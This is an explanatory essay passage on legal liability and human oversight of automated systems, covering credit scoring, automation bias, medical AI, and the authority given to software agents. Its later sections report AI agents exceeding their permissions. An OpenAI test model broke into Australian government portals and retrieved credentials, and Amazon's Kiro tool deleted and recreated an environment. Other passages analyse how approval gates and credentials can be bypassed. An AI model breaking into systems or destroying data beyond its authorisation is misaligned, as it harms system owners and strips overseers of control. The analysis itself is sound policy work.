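The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a car or separately. A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. A court assessing safety must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer remains liable for a defect that arises later from an update it controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The makers of Matthias's self-adjusting lift could no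 longer avoid liability just by arguing that it had changed since they sold it.

If claimants present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

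These rules would have helped the claimants in *Benavides* when Tesla told them that crash data did not exist. They might not have settled the dispute over the accelerator, because Tesla could still have argued that the car had worked as designed and that the driver had overridden it.

The directive would have made the greatest difference to who pays the driver's 67% share. When a defect and a third party's conduct together cause harm, the directive does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A bystander could therefore claim the whole compensable loss from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover the driver's share from the driver. On the Florida jury's valuation, the manufacturer would be liable for $129 million instead of $42.57 million, although European courts usually award much less for pain and suffering, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

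An injured driver gets less protection because a court may reduce or refuse compensation when the claimant's own fault contributed to the damage. Under this rule, McGee's passengers could have claimed full compensation, but McGee might have received less or nothing.

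## Human approval of automated decisions

Banks, welfare offices, employers and hospitals often use software that recommends a decision, and nothing happens until a person approves it. This reverses the arrangement in the road and air accidents, where a machine acted and a person was supposed to step in. The reviewer has formal authority to refuse and usually has more time than a driver, but may see only a score without the reasons for it, and may have hundreds of other cases to clear the same day.

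According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector innovation body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, human approval matters legally in Britain for two reasons. It helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and if it is, the person affected has extra rights. Data protection law can also separately require human review. An organisation therefore has a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer never changes anything, but LOTI and Shoosmiths warn that the review must be more than a token gesture.

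### Three kinds of human involvement

People call almost any arrangement in which a person approves automated decisions a "human in the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three versions using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a machine can compute. It treats the human as an "oracle", an outside source that a program can consult for an answer.

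In passive monitoring, the program computes a result for every case (a total function) without input from the human overseer (the oracle). For example, a clerk may watch benefit decisions scroll past on a screen, but the decisions would be the same if the clerk were absent.

With a single final action, the program turns each case into one question, and the human's answer is the result. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction. If *x* is a loan application and *f*(*x*) is the summary that the software prepares, then

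decision(*x*) = human(*f*(*x*))

A loan officer makes the final decision, but the software determines what information the officer sees. Suppose two applicants have the same score, one because of unpaid debts and the other because of a clerical error. If the summary shows only the score, an officer who relies on it has no basis for treating the applicants differently.

In repeated interaction (a Turing reduction), the program can consult the human many times, and later questions can depend on earlier answers. A doctor might reject a suggested diagnosis, add a test result, and ask for alternatives. This gives the doctor the most influence, but makes it harder to establish afterwards who contributed what. When a person only clicks to approve the final result, a court has an obvious person to hold responsible, even though that person may have contributed very little.

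Chiodo and colleagues argue that British and EU law overlooks these differences and relies on arrangements that may not achieve what legislators want. They also warn against making the human a scapegoat.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

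Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the bank's decision was the only one, the article did not apply to SCHUFA.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled otherwise in December 2023. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) works through three conditions:

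- There must be a decision. The court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- It must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases".

The score itself was therefore an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. Even if a bank employee signed the refusal, the score was more than preparation because it had already played the "determining role".

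The court was also worried that splitting the work between two companies would leave a gap in OQ's protection, because neither company would be both obliged and able to explain the score. SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score, but would have had no duty to explain it if only the bank were treated as having made a decision. The bank might have had that duty, but generally did not have the information.

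The ruling prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. It left the German court to check whether German law validly authorised the scoring. The ruling did not entitle OQ to a loan.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, doubted that a score is a decision and noted how much the result depended on the German court's factual finding. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only advice at another, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it. Agreement with the score is also an imperfect sign that the human contributed nothing, since a careful banker would usually agree with a good scoring system. But the court put the duty to explain on the company able to perform it, as the ordering of responsibility and ability recommends.

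The judgment leaves open how much work a reviewer must do when the score is only one factor among several. European data protection authorities had addressed this in guidelines they endorsed in 2018, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

### The letter that was not a decision

The facts are almost reversed in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), where the automated document favoured the citizen and the government did not want to be bound by it. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the tax office to cancel. After speaking to both men, a tax officer typed some details into a template, and the system generated and sent a letter that the officer never read.

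The letter said, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43", and described this figure as including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest. About A$318,000 depended on whether the letter recorded a decision.

Two of the three judges held that the officer had made no decision to cancel the interest. They agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The officer had reached no conclusion on the interest and had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered it.

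Justice Kerr dissented. The officer had the authority to cancel the interest and was doing his normal job, and nothing warned Pintarich that the letter was a mistake. Kerr saw no difference between this case and one in which an official dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it unread. He thought the office should not be able to disown the letter because of what the officer had been thinking. He also thought the majority's idea of a decision was becoming outdated because government departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk.

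The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. A commentator at The Tax Institute (2018) complained that asking whether a decision had been made was of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

The court in *SCHUFA* treated a score as a decision although no human had made one, and this protected the person it described. The taxpayer in *Pintarich* lost because the court held that there was no decision without a human conclusion. *SCHUFA* was about privacy rights, while *Pintarich* was about whether an official had used a statutory power. The Australian letter also came from a clerical mistake, and the majority thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often. They accepted that their test might not suit every issue, and Australian statutes can expressly let computers make decisions, as the law on registering business names does. The court did not consider Pintarich's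 alternative arguments, that the letter was a binding contract or a promise the office could not go back on, because he raised them too late.

Even so, the majority's rule puts the risk on the wrong party. The tax office chose the template and could have told its officer to read the letter before it went out, whereas Pintarich could not have prevented the mistake. An agency could also use the rule against someone challenging an automated refusal, by replying that nobody made a decision. Kerr's approach would hold an agency to what it sends out, whether or not the official paid attention.

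### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the EU's rule on automated decisions when it left the Union, but has since replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, specify by regulation which cases qualify.

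The Act also loosens the rules for decisions classed as automated. EU law prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies. Britain now allows most of them and keeps the prohibition, with exceptions, mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Organisations that make significant automated decisions must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

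An organisation can avoid these duties by making the human involvement meaningful. It may also fail to carry them out because it wrongly believes the involvement is already meaningful. Someone rejected by software alone is entitled to have a human look at the case. The same right applies when a manager approved the software's list without reading it, but the person rejected first has to find out that this happened.

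The same section contains a weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision is entirely automated under this test only if the process gives a human no *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an analyst could intervene but never does, although the analyst's involvement would hardly be meaningful.

Employers may often mistake automated hiring decisions for human ones. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It found that many of those using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted by Chambers. According to Inside Privacy, many employers had described their tools as decision support. Thirty employers are too few to show how widespread the practice is, but the regulator's impact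 assessment (ICO, 2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement human involvement inconsistently. In March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance on the new test, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

### What the EU AI Act requires

These privacy rules depend on whether a human was sufficiently involved. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires companies to make that involvement possible. This requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in credit, hiring, welfare and medicine. The Act divides the work between the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it.

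The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The table compares these duties with the four things a person needs for practical control.

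| What the overseer needs | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Enable them to monitor the system and interpret its output correctly | Follow the instructions for use |
| Skill | Enable them to understand the system's capacities and limits, and the risk of over-relying on it | Choose competent people and train them |
| Means of intervening | Enable them to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely | Give them the authority to do so |
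| Time | No specific requirement | Only the general duty of "necessary support" |

The Act's greatest weakness is that it sets no minimum time for reviewing each case. An employer can give a trained employee a clear display, an override button and permission to use it, but still expect a decision every ten seconds. One could argue that the employee lacks the necessary support, or that nobody can effectively oversee a system at that speed, but a minimum time would be easier to enforce.

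Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a modest goal, since a person can know about the bias and still have it. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities.

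None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start applying to many systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new dates in the text on EUR-Lex are:

| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as credit assessment and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
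| Systems already in use on the relevant date | Only once their design changes significantly |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A bank that starts using a credit model in 2026 and never changes it significantly could therefore stay outside these rules indefinitely, but a welfare office must comply by August 2030 even if it never changes its system.

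### Whether reviewers correct mistakes

All these laws assume that a competent person who looks at a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. In "The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms" (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot perform the oversight expected of them. Green argues that the policies also give agencies a reason to adopt faulty software and let both the agency and the vendor blame the person who approved the result.

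"Automation Bias in Mammography" (Dratsch et al., 2023) gives some indication of how often reviewers correct errors. In the study, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of cancer risk. They believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each scan, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of the 40 in the main set wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
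|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. The participants were trained specialists doing their normal kind of work, and unlike drivers, they didn't have to stay alert through hours when nothing happened. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it does not show exactly how much of the error the suggestions caused.

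A reviewer can also overrule a correct recommendation. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes. The review then changes the share of correct decisions by

*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *w*

Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 5% wrong. A reviewer who corrects 20% of the errors fixes 100 claims. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,500 correct decisions, that adds 95 errors, so reviewing all 10,000 claims produces a net gain of five correct decisions. If the reviewer wrongly changes 2%, the review adds more errors than it fixes. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen (2019), people who used an algorithm to help them make predictions about loans and criminal defendants could not reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy.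 The participants were members of the public recruited online, so trained officials might do better.

The best reply to Green is a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova of a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Software gave them risk scores, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had information from the call and other records. In the terms of Chiodo and colleagues, they made a single final decision without depending entirely on the software's summary.

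These findings are compatible because the radiologists looked at the same image that the AI had supposedly analysed, while the hotline staff had information that the software lacked. Reviewers are more likely to catch errors when they have an independent source of information, so giving a loan officer the applicant's explanation could help more than a warning about automation bias.

The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in "Humans in the Loop" (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person is for. The person might correct errors, explain decisions, treat applicants with respect, slow the process down or be accountable for the result. A reviewer who suits one of these roles may be useless in another. For example, an official who listens sympathetically to a rejected claimant may serve the claimant's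 dignity without ever finding a statistical error.

Andrew Clark's *Humans in the Loop* summarises recommendations that lawmakers should state which role the human has and why, and regulate the human and the machine as one system. The rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices provide models, since they cover interfaces, training and the handover of control. Robertson recommends a similar approach for courts judging a driver and a car.

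This also partly defends human review against Green, since a reviewer who adds little accuracy may still give people someone to appeal to. But an agency that defends its reviewers this way should not also cite them as proof that its software is safe. Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit the plan to public review. Those requirements would prevent some bad systems, but they would do less for a claimant whom an existing system has already refused and who needs someone who can reverse the decision.

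### Who is liable if the overseer fails

The AI Act's oversight duties do not determine who compensates a person harmed by a bad decision. They apply to providers and deployers, not to the employee who reviews the output. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower), but the fine does not go to the victim. AIhub notes that the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make compensation claims easier, but withdrew it.

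Victims therefore have to rely on other laws. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, and an employee approves the rejection as one of 400 in an hour, or one every nine seconds. The applicant's most obvious claim is against the employer, such as for discrimination or a breach of data protection law. If the employer set the pace, it is largely to blame for the employee's failure to catch the mistake, and a court might treat a breach of Article 26 as evidence of this. If the software did not show the employee information that would have revealed the mistake, the employer may try to recover its loss from the software's provider.

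The EU's new product liability rules would not help this applicant much. They cover death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not the loss of a salary or a loan. A patient injured because a doctor approved a defective system's advice could claim compensation under them.

Victims usually sue the employer, so the reviewer rarely pays damages but can still lose their job or professional licence. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest describes AI overseers using Elish and Hwang's idea of the "liability sponge", a person who absorbs liability for an automated system's failures. The idea fits a reviewer who has nine seconds per case better than one who had the full file and half an hour to read it, but approved the recommendation without opening the file.

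### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Doctors face more legal risk than most people who review automated decisions, because a patient can sue them for malpractice. The legal question is usually whether they met the standard of care expected of a competent doctor, and in the United States a jury often decides it.

In "When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?", Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) tested how jurors might judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI. They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story in which the AI recommended either the standard dose of a cancer drug or an unusual one, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then judged whether the doctor had acted reasonably.

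Participants judged doctors more favorably when they accepted an AI's advice to give standard care than when they rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect doctors in the same way. To some extent, participants therefore treated following the AI's advice as a sign of reasonable care.

A later experiment, "Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists" (2025), shows how AI can become evidence against a doctor. Michael Bernstein and colleagues described a radiologist who was sued after missing a brain bleed. Only the information about the AI changed between versions of the case.

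| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% |
| The AI also found nothing, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

Participants were almost 23 percentage points more likely to side against the radiologist when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI warning than when the AI had made the same mistake. The difference disappeared when participants were told about the AI's false alarms. A defence lawyer therefore has a strong reason to show the jury the system's error rates. In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, participants again judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had detected the cancer.

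Both experiments asked individuals to read a short description, so they lacked the expert witnesses, judge's instructions and group discussion of a real trial. But doctors may respond to the risk of liability before any case reaches court. A radiologist who expects a jury to see every rejected warning might order more tests after alerts they believe are false. This protects the radiologist, but they are no longer exercising the independent judgment that the law was meant to ensure.

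In 2019, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, adopted a policy on liability for medical AI. It states that developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and that they must accept this liability, for example by carrying medical liability insurance. If someone requires doctors to use a system and so prevents them from reducing its risks, the AMA wants that party to be liable instead.

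The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in this position, and its policy does not bind courts. But the argument fits systems such as IDx-DR, which American regulators authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the image. A family doctor who uses it may be unable to check the result, and the system's maker has accepted liability for its performance.

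The AMA's rule for autonomous systems does not cover a product that only advises a doctor. A company that sells software as a recommendation for a doctor to confirm leaves more of the malpractice risk with the doctor than one that sells equally accurate software as an autonomous diagnosis. Similarly, a carmaker that sells driver assistance leaves more of the liability with the driver. Whether the doctor's share is fair depends on whether the doctor can check the recommendation against something other than the software's output.

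## Software agents acting on a user's permission

A software agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using permissions a person or company has given it. While human reviewers in banks and hospitals approve one decision at a time, an agent may take hundreds of actions after a single instruction. It can send emails, buy goods or change a live website, often without anyone checking each step.

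A user's instruction to a software agent usually describes a result and leaves the steps open. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that the agent's authority is often much less explicit than the outcome the user wants. In their example of an assistant that organises a busy week, the user may be happy for it to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, yet access to the calendar allows it to do both.

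### How people release authority to an agent

People limit what an agent can do mainly through four devices.

| Device | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | A password, key or token lets the agent into another system | The other system may be unable to tell the agent from the person whose credential it uses |
| Tool permission | The software around the model offers it only certain functions, such as reading files | A broad function, such as running any command, can do the work of many narrow ones |
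| Spending limit | A payment service refuses purchases above a set amount | Whether the user wanted a purchase below the limit |
| Approval prompt | The software pauses until a person agrees to an action | Whether the person understood the action |

A written instruction such as "do not touch the live database" limits what the agent is authorised to do, but an agent that holds a credential for that database can still delete the data. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes this point about an incident in which the same failure could affect both a database and its backups. A warning in the prompt did not reduce the possible damage, which depended on what the agent was able to do.

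Mirsky and colleagues note that repeated approval prompts burden users. A user who has to approve every step may start approving whole batches or switch the prompts off. An approval step also gives no protection if the software can continue after a refusal. Jarmak therefore distinguishes an advisory review, which may only record that somebody objected, from an effective gate, where a refusal stops the action. She recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, since a good record of editing test files is no evidence that it can safely delete customer data.

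### What an agent can do and what it may do

In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), Wu, Wang and Zhang of the Chinese security company Havenlon offer a method for separating permission to do something from the power to make it happen. They distinguish nine kinds of authority. The table shows how these apply to a coding agent that might delete a company's live database.

| Kind of authority | What it controls | Who might hold it |
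|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Submitting a request | The agent |
| Authorization | Whether the rules permit the request | The company, through its access policy |
| Approval | Consent to this particular request | An engineer |
| Command | Turning the request into an instruction a machine can execute | The agent |
| Policy decision | Applying the current rules | The access-control service |
| Policy update | Changing those rules | A system administrator |
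| Veto | Blocking the deletion on a given route | The database's deletion lock |
| Execution | Being able to make the deletion happen | Depends on how the other powers combine |
| Evidence | Producing, keeping or suppressing the records | Whoever controls the logs |

Wu and colleagues use "authority" for any power that changes which outcomes are possible, whether or not it is legitimate. Their *execution authority* is therefore close to what engineers of automated cars call ability. A group of actors has execution authority if it can cause the action without needing a decision from anyone outside the group. The group is minimal if no smaller group within it could do the same.

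Suppose the database accepts a deletion only if the agent sends the command and the engineer approves it. The minimal group is then the agent and the engineer together. If the agent also holds an administrator's key that bypasses the approval step, the agent alone is a minimal group. The company's policy may still require an engineer to approve every deletion, but in practice the engineer no longer controls whether one happens.

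Adding approvers does not necessarily help. If the same administrator can reset two approvers' accounts, they count as one, because that administrator could supply both approvals. Exceptional routes may also require fewer parties than the ordinary one. When Wu and colleagues analysed a model of their own company's protocol, the ordinary route needed five independently controlled parties, but replacing a certificate reduced the number to three. They present the method as an analytical tool, and it can miss powers that nobody has listed.

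### Software is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A human agent who exceeds their authority may be personally liable to the party they dealt with, but a program has no assets and owes no duties. Courts therefore start by attributing a program's actions to the person or company that deployed it.

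*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) began when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to another page of the site stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. When Air Canada refused the claim, Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

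The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its site and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts. It also rests on Air Canada's own negligence, so it does not establish that a company must pay for every mistake its software makes.

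Contract law can bind a company without any finding of carelessness. Under section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. If a company tells its purchasing agent to order 10 chairs and it orders 100, the company may well have bought 100 chairs. Section 10 lets an individual cancel some mistakes they make when dealing with somebody else's program, but not mistakes their own program makes. For those, they would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, where it often matters whether the other side knew about the error.

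In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a trade. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own program. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems stopped the exchange from receiving market prices. The exchange then automatically sold some customers' bitcoin to B2C2's program at about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market price of ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

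Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 must have known. The majority looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had set the 10-bitcoin price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data, not to exploit anyone's mistake. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine was liable for reversing them. Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have realised that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

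The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that they always gave the same output for the same input. A modern agent may choose a price that no programmer wrote down. If courts still ask what a human had in mind beforehand, they will often find that nobody had considered the price, and the agent's user could keep the profit from a price that a human trader would have recognised as a mistake. Mance's approach handles this better because it also considers what people should realise once they see the result.

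### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The claimant must still prove the ordinary elements of the claim, so the law does not create strict liability, under which a defendant is liable even without fault.

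A company whose agent deletes records may not avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent decided to delete them. Even on the same facts, it may still argue that it tested the agent carefully and that no reasonable company would have expected the deletion. This shifts the argument from what the software did to what the people around it knew and could have done.

### One deletion and three possible defendants

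Suppose a Californian company sells appointment software to clinics. An engineer asks a coding agent from an outside provider to remove old test data. The company has given the agent a credential that works on both the test and live systems. The agent lists 40 commands under the heading "Clean up unused tables", and the engineer approves them all with one click. The 31st command deletes the clinics' live appointments and a later one deletes the backups, costing the clinics $600,000.

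The clinics' clearest claim is against the company for breach of contract. The company promised them a working service and is still bound by that promise when its software causes the failure, though the contract may limit what it has to pay. The clinics could also allege negligence, since the company chose the credential and kept the backups where the same agent could delete them. But American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between parties who already have a contract.

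That rule also makes a negligence claim against the engineer difficult, and the engineer has no contract with the clinics. If a negligence claim succeeded, the employer would normally be vicariously liable, and California generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. The engineer is more likely to be dismissed than to have to pay damages.

The company may try to recover its loss from the model provider. Commercial software terms typically make the customer responsible for checking the output and cap the provider's liability, often at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If the company pays $3,000 a month, the cap is $36,000, or 6% of the clinics' loss. The clinics have not agreed to this cap, but to recover from the provider they would need to show that it owed them a duty or sold a defective product. The European Union's new product liability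 rules would not help them, because they cover destroyed data only if it was not used for professional purposes.

AB 316 would prevent both the company and the provider from using the agent's autonomy as a defense. Each could still blame the other, so the details of the approval would matter.

| What the evidence shows | Whose fault it points to |
|---|---|
| The prompt clearly showed that the command would delete live appointments, and the engineer had time to read it | The engineer, and through them the employer |
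| The task needed only the test system, but the company supplied a credential for both | The employer |
| The provider's software hid the deletion behind a harmless summary | The provider |
| The software ran the command after the engineer had refused it | The provider |

In the first case, the engineer had practical control and did not use it, while in the last, the engineer did everything the role required and still could not prevent the loss. A court could not tell from a log that records only "approved" or "rejected" whether the engineer had seen the deletion.

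### The breach of the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to the company's statement, the model had difficulty finding the figures and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take" (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

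OpenAI's review also found activity on three other Australian sites. The four cases show different relationships between access and permission.

| Service | What the agents did | Whether they had permission |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | Ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files | No |
| New South Wales crime statistics | Used credentials that a public mapping tool supplies to browsers, and received configuration data and logs | The tool was public, but it returned more than crime statistics |
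| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics and settings | Unclear, and dependent on the agency's access policies |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded apparently public data, and tried and failed to get past access controls | Apparently yes for the data, no for the attempts |

The company reported finding no evidence that the agents had accessed individual medical records.

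OpenAI accepts in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The legal consequences are disputed. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants Australia to prosecute the company and says it could have prevented such intrusions by disconnecting the computer from the internet. The lawyer Blaine Hattie, who would not say whether there had been an offence, explains the obstacle to prosecution in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026): an AI agent has no legal personality and cannot have intent or knowledge, so prosecutors would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it had the necessary intent or knowledge.

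American prosecutors would face a similar problem. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that several AI companies have disclosed intrusions by their models. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's apparent intention to the company. Michael Zweiback, a former prosecutor, thinks the department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. But the Act's offence of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional access, so reckless testing alone would not be enough for that charge.

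These obstacles concern criminal law. In a civil case, Australia could argue that OpenAI was negligent to give a model with reduced safeguards access to the internet. If it sued in California, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from using the model's autonomy as a defense, but the company could argue that the intrusion was unforeseeable. The timing gives that argument some support, because the breach came a month before OpenAI disclosed that another of its systems had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. But developers train agents to get around obstacles, and an access control is an obstacle. After the 2026 disclosures, no developer could plausibly call such an intrusion unforeseeable.

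OpenAI's response after finding the breach is easier to judge because people made those decisions. Stone's *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026) notes that the company took 54 days to discover the intrusion and another 30 to report it. It then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agency first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and that the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

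The first email also shows why Wu and colleagues treat control over evidence as a separate power. In it, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but 18 days later it publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in the meantime. Until the agency had investigated for itself, though, it depended on the account of the company whose agent had broken in.

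The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. New national standards, also expected that year, may require AI companies to report accidental intrusions. A reporting duty would avoid the question of intent, because a company can report an intrusion even if its agent behaved unexpectedly.

### Amazon's "user error"

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool had contributed to a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The story, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Amazon's tool Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December and that Kiro had determined it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

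Amazon published a correction the next day. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. The outage affected one cloud cost-tracking service in one region, and no customers had asked about it. According to Gizmodo, the company also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

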